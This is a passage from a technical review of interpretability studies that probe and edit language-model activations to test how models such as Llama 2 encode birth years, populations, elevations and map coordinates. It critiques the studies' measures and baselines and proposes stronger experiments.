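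Component 2 still scores 0.87, which shows that the direction has an order, but not that the model uses it as a fine scale. A rank correlation ignores the size of each change, and flat stretches lower it only slightly. If a model gave just two answers, an early year for the lower half of the edits and a late year for the upper half, the Spearman correlation would be $\sqrt{3}/2$, or about 0.87.

For the German town of Zittau, the unedited model gave a population of 40,000. Edits in one direction along the first population component lowered this to 12,000. In the other direction, the answer jumped to 10 million at $\alpha_s = 0.1$, then to 1.3 billion and finally to 7.5 billion, for a Spearman correlation of 0.98. Heinzerling and Inui point out that the last two figures have been the populations of China and of the world, so they probably appeared often in the model's training data. They also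 suspect that the way the tokenizer splits numbers contributes to the jumps.

The regression is another likely cause. If it used raw populations, which a few giant countries and continents dominate, the first component would point mostly from towns towards countries. Moving Zittau's representation along it might make the town resemble a country instead of a larger town. A direction fitted to the logarithm of population would test this, because moving Zittau along it should raise the model's population estimate through 100,000 and then a million.

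### Why elevation responds so well

On average across the 100 names, the edits in Llama 2 13B worked better for some properties than for others, and the properties did not rank in the order expected from the regressions.

| Property | Best R² of the regression | Mean Spearman correlation of the edits |
|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Elevation | 0.43 | 0.88 |
| Population | 0.79 | 0.65 |
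| Longitude | 0.79 | 0.55 |

The year in which a person started work, which was not among the original six properties, scored 0.90.

Elevation has by far the worst regression and the best edits in the table. The two results are compatible because they measure different things. Suppose the model's answer for a town is $p + e$, where $p$ is the town's position along the direction and $e$ is everything else that affects the answer. If $p$ and $e$ are independent, the direction predicts the answers of different towns with

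$$R^2 = \frac{\text{Var}(p)}{\text{Var}(p) + \text{Var}(e)}$$

With an R² of 0.43, $e$ varies more than $p$ does. But an edit changes $p$ for one town and leaves $e$ alone, so a larger edit raises the answer more. Similarly, the position of the accelerator is a poor guide to the speed of different cars on different hills, but pressing it makes any of them go faster. The scores also differ because a few very high places strongly affect R² but not a rank correlation.

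Longitude has the opposite pattern. One reason may be that each edit uses a single component, and for longitude in this model the first component reaches less than half of the best R². Another may be that places in the Americas have negative longitudes. If an edit pushed the model towards bigger numbers regardless of sign, it might move a town from 71° west to 90° west, which counts as a decrease. Scoring eastern and western places separately would show whether this happens.

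### One scale for many properties

Heinzerling and Inui looked for such side effects by editing along the direction for one property and asking the model about another. They tried all combinations of nine properties, the original six and three more. Edits along a birth-year direction, for example, changed the year of death that the model stated, with a mean Spearman correlation of 0.68.

| Model | Effect on the intended property | Effect on other properties |
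|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.85 | 0.58 |

In the smaller 7B model, editing along a direction fitted to one property changes its answers about the others almost as reliably. Heinzerling and Inui hypothesize that this model's properties share a generic scale from small to large, which it converts into years, metres or inhabitants depending on the question, and that the 13B model mixes this scale with more specific ones. They say the hypothesis needs more work. A shared scale would also help explain the elevation results, since an edit could raise a town's stated height without changing anything specific to height.

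The confound is that the properties are related in the world. Someone born later will normally die later, so a model that moves the year of death along with the year of birth may just be keeping the two dates consistent. Population is also related to latitude and elevation, since the northern hemisphere has more people than the southern and high places tend to have fewer inhabitants.

The last of these relationships can help distinguish between the explanations. If the model were keeping its answers consistent with the world, raising a town's elevation should lower its population, whereas if the two properties shared a scale, both would rise. Some real-world correlations are positive and others negative, so they would partly cancel in an average over all pairs of properties. Assuming that Heinzerling and Inui kept the signs when they averaged, their values of 0.53 and 0.58 fit a shared scale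 better, though the individual pairs would be stronger evidence.

They leave open how such a scale would work. An edit that adds 100 years to a birth date might add 100 metres to an elevation, or it might add an amount that is as large for an elevation as 100 years is for a birth date, such as 1,000 metres. The first result would suggest that the direction encodes a number, and the second that it encodes a position between low and high.

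The 13B model's average of 0.85 does not fit well with its scores for single properties. Nine scores with that average add up to 7.65, and the five known scores add up to 3.82, so the other four would have to average about 0.96. With scores of 0.55 and 0.65 among the nine, the standard deviation would also be at least 0.13, but Heinzerling and Inui report the average as 0.85 ± 0.07. Either the ± refers to something else, or the two sets of results come from different components or runs. The claim that the larger model has more specific directions depends on this average, so it is less certain than it looks.

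### Was Cristiano born before Messi?

If a model uses a scale of birth years, edits along it should also affect questions that never ask for a year. El-Shangiti and colleagues tested this with comparisons such as "Was Cristiano born before Messi?" They added a multiple of the first PLS component for birth year to the activation at the last token of the second name, one layer at a time. They then measured the share of questions whose answer changed. In Llama 3 8B, for comparisons of birth and death years, edits along the PLS component changed clearly more answers than edits along a random direction. The gap was small for latitude, perhaps because the model did little better than guess on those comparisons.

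The measure counts any changed answer as a success, even if it changes in the wrong direction. Cristiano was born in 1985 and Messi in 1987, so the correct answer to whether Cristiano was born first is yes. Moving Messi's birth year to 1980 should change the answer to no, while moving it to 2000 should not change it. An edit towards later years should only ever turn a no into a yes, but the measure also counts a yes that becomes a no. In Qwen2.5 7B, the changes may not be between yes and no at all. With the worst wording of the question, the model was right only 4 per cent of the time, so it must often have answered something other than yes or no, although the researchers chose the wording that worked best.

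The random baseline is also easy to beat. A vector drawn from a normal distribution spreads its length evenly over thousands of dimensions, and real activations hardly vary in most of them. A harder baseline would be the difference between a model's activations for two people born in the same year. El-Shangiti and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test how much the results depend on the size of the edit. They conclude that the models first retrieve the two values and then compare them, but their experiment supports only the weaker claim that these directions influence the comparison.

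The effect faded to zero after about the first half of the layers, presumably because attention had already carried the information to the end of the question. Heinzerling and Inui's edits to Llama 2 also worked best in early layers, whereas probes on Llama 2 score highest from the middle layers onwards. The layers where a value is easiest to read evidently differ from those where changing it has the most effect.

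### Moving cities across the map

For places, Chen and colleagues used a probe to edit the activations of city names in two small models, GPT-Neo and DeBERTa. At each step they changed the activation slightly to move the probe's prediction either towards chosen coordinates or away from them. When they moved Tokyo's activation towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires, a classifier that predicts the country from GPT-Neo's last layer gave higher scores to Argentina and Brazil and lower scores to Japan, China and South Korea. These changes made geographic sense but were too small to change the classifier's answer.

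Chen and colleagues then had GPT-Neo complete sentences that ended with "is located in the country of". Moving cities closer to their true positions raised accuracy by only 0.18 percentage points, while moving them away reduced it to nearly zero. They suggest that the model was already performing close to its best, so only losing spatial information had much effect.

The two edits are not comparable in size, however. For a linear probe with weights $w$, squared error and step size $\eta$, each step changes the probe's error $\epsilon$ to

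$$\epsilon' = \epsilon\,\big(1 \pm 2\eta\lVert w\rVert^2\big)$$

with a minus for steps towards the truth and a plus for steps away from it. Suppose that $2\eta\lVert w\rVert^2$ is 0.05 and the probe starts out 10 degrees wrong. After 80 steps, the number used in this experiment, the error is 0.2 degrees in one direction and about 500 degrees in the other, which is nowhere on Earth. An activation pushed that far may fail for reasons that have nothing to do with geography. The Tokyo experiment is better evidence because it aims at a real place and produces the right kind of change.

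### Neurons that respond to place and date

Gurnee and Tegmark looked for neurons in the model that act like probes. Like a probe, a neuron in a feed-forward block computes a weighted sum of an activation's coordinates. It then writes its result back along another direction. If the neuron's weights point nearly the same way as the probe's, the model itself responds to something close to the probe's direction, using weights that no researcher chose. Gurnee and Tegmark found several such neurons in Llama 2, which responded to places or dates across different types of entity, such as cities and lakes.

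The activation of one neuron in layer 19 of Llama 2 7B correlated at 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. Researchers gave the model a title and creator followed by "was written in 19", so that the next digit would give the decade. When they held the neuron's activation at several different values, the predicted decade changed for all three works they tested, a song, a film and a book. This is direct evidence that the model uses the neuron to predict dates, though from very few examples.

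They also set single neurons to zero while the model read Wikipedia, and listed the ten passages where zeroing each neuron most worsened the prediction of the next token. For one space neuron, seven of the ten tokens to be predicted were "Aw" or "Am", codes for tropical climates. For another, five were "Europe". This suggests that the model uses location to predict other things, such as climate codes, and doesn't just recall coordinates on request.

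The evidence for the time neurons is less clear. Only two of the twenty passages listed for two of these neurons were missing a digit of a year. Most were missing the start of a name or title, as in a passage about a song released in June 1993 as the fourth single from an album. A neuron that encoded the date would help identify the album, but so would one that responded to nineties pop music in general. The lists also include only the worst cases, so they don't show how much any of these neurons affects the model's predictions on average.

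### Following the curve

All the edits so far move activations along straight lines, but much of the evidence suggests that activations for ordered values lie on curves. If the curve is a semicircle, a straight line from one end to the other follows the diameter. If the model's answer depends on the angle seen from the centre, the answer will stay at the first value until halfway and then jump to the last, skipping the values in between. The plateaus and jumps in Popper's case could have a similar cause. Heinzerling and Inui themselves think one-dimensional edits are probably too simple.

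Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared the two routes in Llama 3.1 8B. They used questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as how old Bob is if Alice is 7 and he is 5 years older. For each correct answer they averaged the activations, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They did the same for the model's output probabilities, which tend to spill over onto neighbouring answers. To measure the distance between two sets of probabilities $p$ and $q$, they used the Hellinger distance,

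$$d_H(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,\lVert\sqrt{p} - \sqrt{q}\rVert$$

which is 0 for identical sets and 1 for sets with no overlap. The table gives the correlation between distances in activation space and distances along the curve of outputs.

| Task | Distance along the curve of activations | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
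| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

They then replaced the model's activation with points along each route. Along the curve, probability moved in order from each answer to its neighbour. Along the straight line, it jumped between non-neighbouring answers, and near the middle an unrelated token sometimes became more likely than any of the answers.

This is the clearest evidence so far that the curvature, as well as the order, affects behaviour. But the edits were in layer 28 of 32, where the model has nearly finished its answer, and the averages grouped questions by that answer. A close match between activations and outputs is less surprising there than it would be in the representation of a named entity. Modell's edits to release years would be a better test if they included a straight route for comparison.

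Sarfati and colleagues found a related side effect in their experiment with lists of random numbers. Moving the activation in a straight line from an average of 300 towards 700 raised the average of Llama 3.2's predictions but made them much more spread out on the way. Moving it along the curve kept the spread close to its original value. For birth years, the equivalent would be an edit that changes the year the model predicts but also makes the model less certain of it.

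A fitted curve can also go wrong. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) reports that a curve drawn through the average activations for letters drifted away from real activations. On a path from age 10 to age 99, a curve of this kind passed through the intermediate ages 95 per cent of the time, but the outputs covered a total Hellinger distance of 8.13. The paper takes this as a sign of overshooting, because the distance between any two sets of probabilities is at most 1. That inference is doubtful, because a path of 89 one-year steps can be much longer than the distance between its ends, and 8.13 averages only 0.09 per step. The drift is the more serious problem, since a curve can pass through every average and still be wrong between them.

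### An edit that works for the wrong reason

Even an edit that produces exactly the intended answer may not reveal what the model normally uses. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that changing a subspace can activate a usually dormant pathway. The paper's toy network takes a number $z$, stores it as $z(1, 0, 1)$ and calculates its output with the weights $(0, 2, 1)$. The output, $z$, comes entirely from the third coordinate. The first coordinate varies with $z$ but has no effect on the output, while the second would affect the output but is always zero.

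Suppose a researcher wants to change $z$ from 0 to 1 by copying only the part of the activation that lies along $(1, 1, 0)$. For $z = 1$ that part is $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$, so the output becomes $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, as if $z$ had changed. But the edit leaves the third coordinate unchanged, and that is the only one that normally carries the signal. The output changes because copying along this direction uses the variation in the first coordinate to make the second coordinate nonzero.

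*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) proposes comparing the effect of such an edit with that of replacing the whole activation. If replacing part of an activation has a larger effect than replacing all of it, the edit is doing something the network does not normally do. In the toy network, replacing the whole activation changes the output by 1, but editing along the most effective single direction changes it by 2.08. This check would catch a direction trained to have the greatest possible effect, but not $(1, 1, 0)$, whose effect is exactly the right size. The paper acknowledges that size alone can't identify the right direction.

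PLS offers some protection here, because a coordinate that never varies has no covariance with the answer and gets no weight. In the toy network, PLS would find $(1, 0, 1)$. But Heinzerling and Inui's edits move one component a long way and leave the others in place, which may create combinations that no real name produces. Shifting five layers could make this worse, because activations are running sums and the shifts may add up.

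### What a decisive test would measure

A stronger experiment would first calibrate the edit in years. If a certain shift changes Popper's stated birth year from 1902 to 1929, the same shift should change the model's estimate of his age in 1950 from about 48 to about 21. The size of the edit needed to reverse a comparison should also depend on the gap between the two people's birth years. Nina Foch was born in 1924, so reversing the answer to whether Popper was born before her would require moving her birth year back by more than 22 years. For Cristiano and Messi, moving Messi's back by a little more than two years would be enough. Moving Foch's or Messi's birth year forward should change neither answer. Edits along a direction that merely disrupts the model would not produce thresholds that match these gaps.

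The experiment should compare each edit with two others. The first replaces the whole activation with that of someone born in the target year, which shows how large an effect is possible. The second shifts the activation by the same distance as the original edit, but in the direction from one person's activation to that of another person born in the same year, which shows how much effect any realistic change would have. Repeating the original edit along a fitted curve would show whether jumps occur because the edit follows a straight line.

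A test of whether a model uses a direction should remove information as well as add it. Setting every person's representation to the same position along the direction would show whether the model needs the direction or also stores the year elsewhere. The successful shifts in Llama 2 show only that moving a representation along the direction can change the answer.

Heinzerling and Inui suggest a test that doesn't require editing activations. If a model compares people by their positions along a direction, it should make mistakes mainly with pairs whose activations are in the wrong order along that direction. El-Shangiti and colleagues had thousands of comparisons that could have tested this, but they removed the ones the models got wrong before fitting their regressions.
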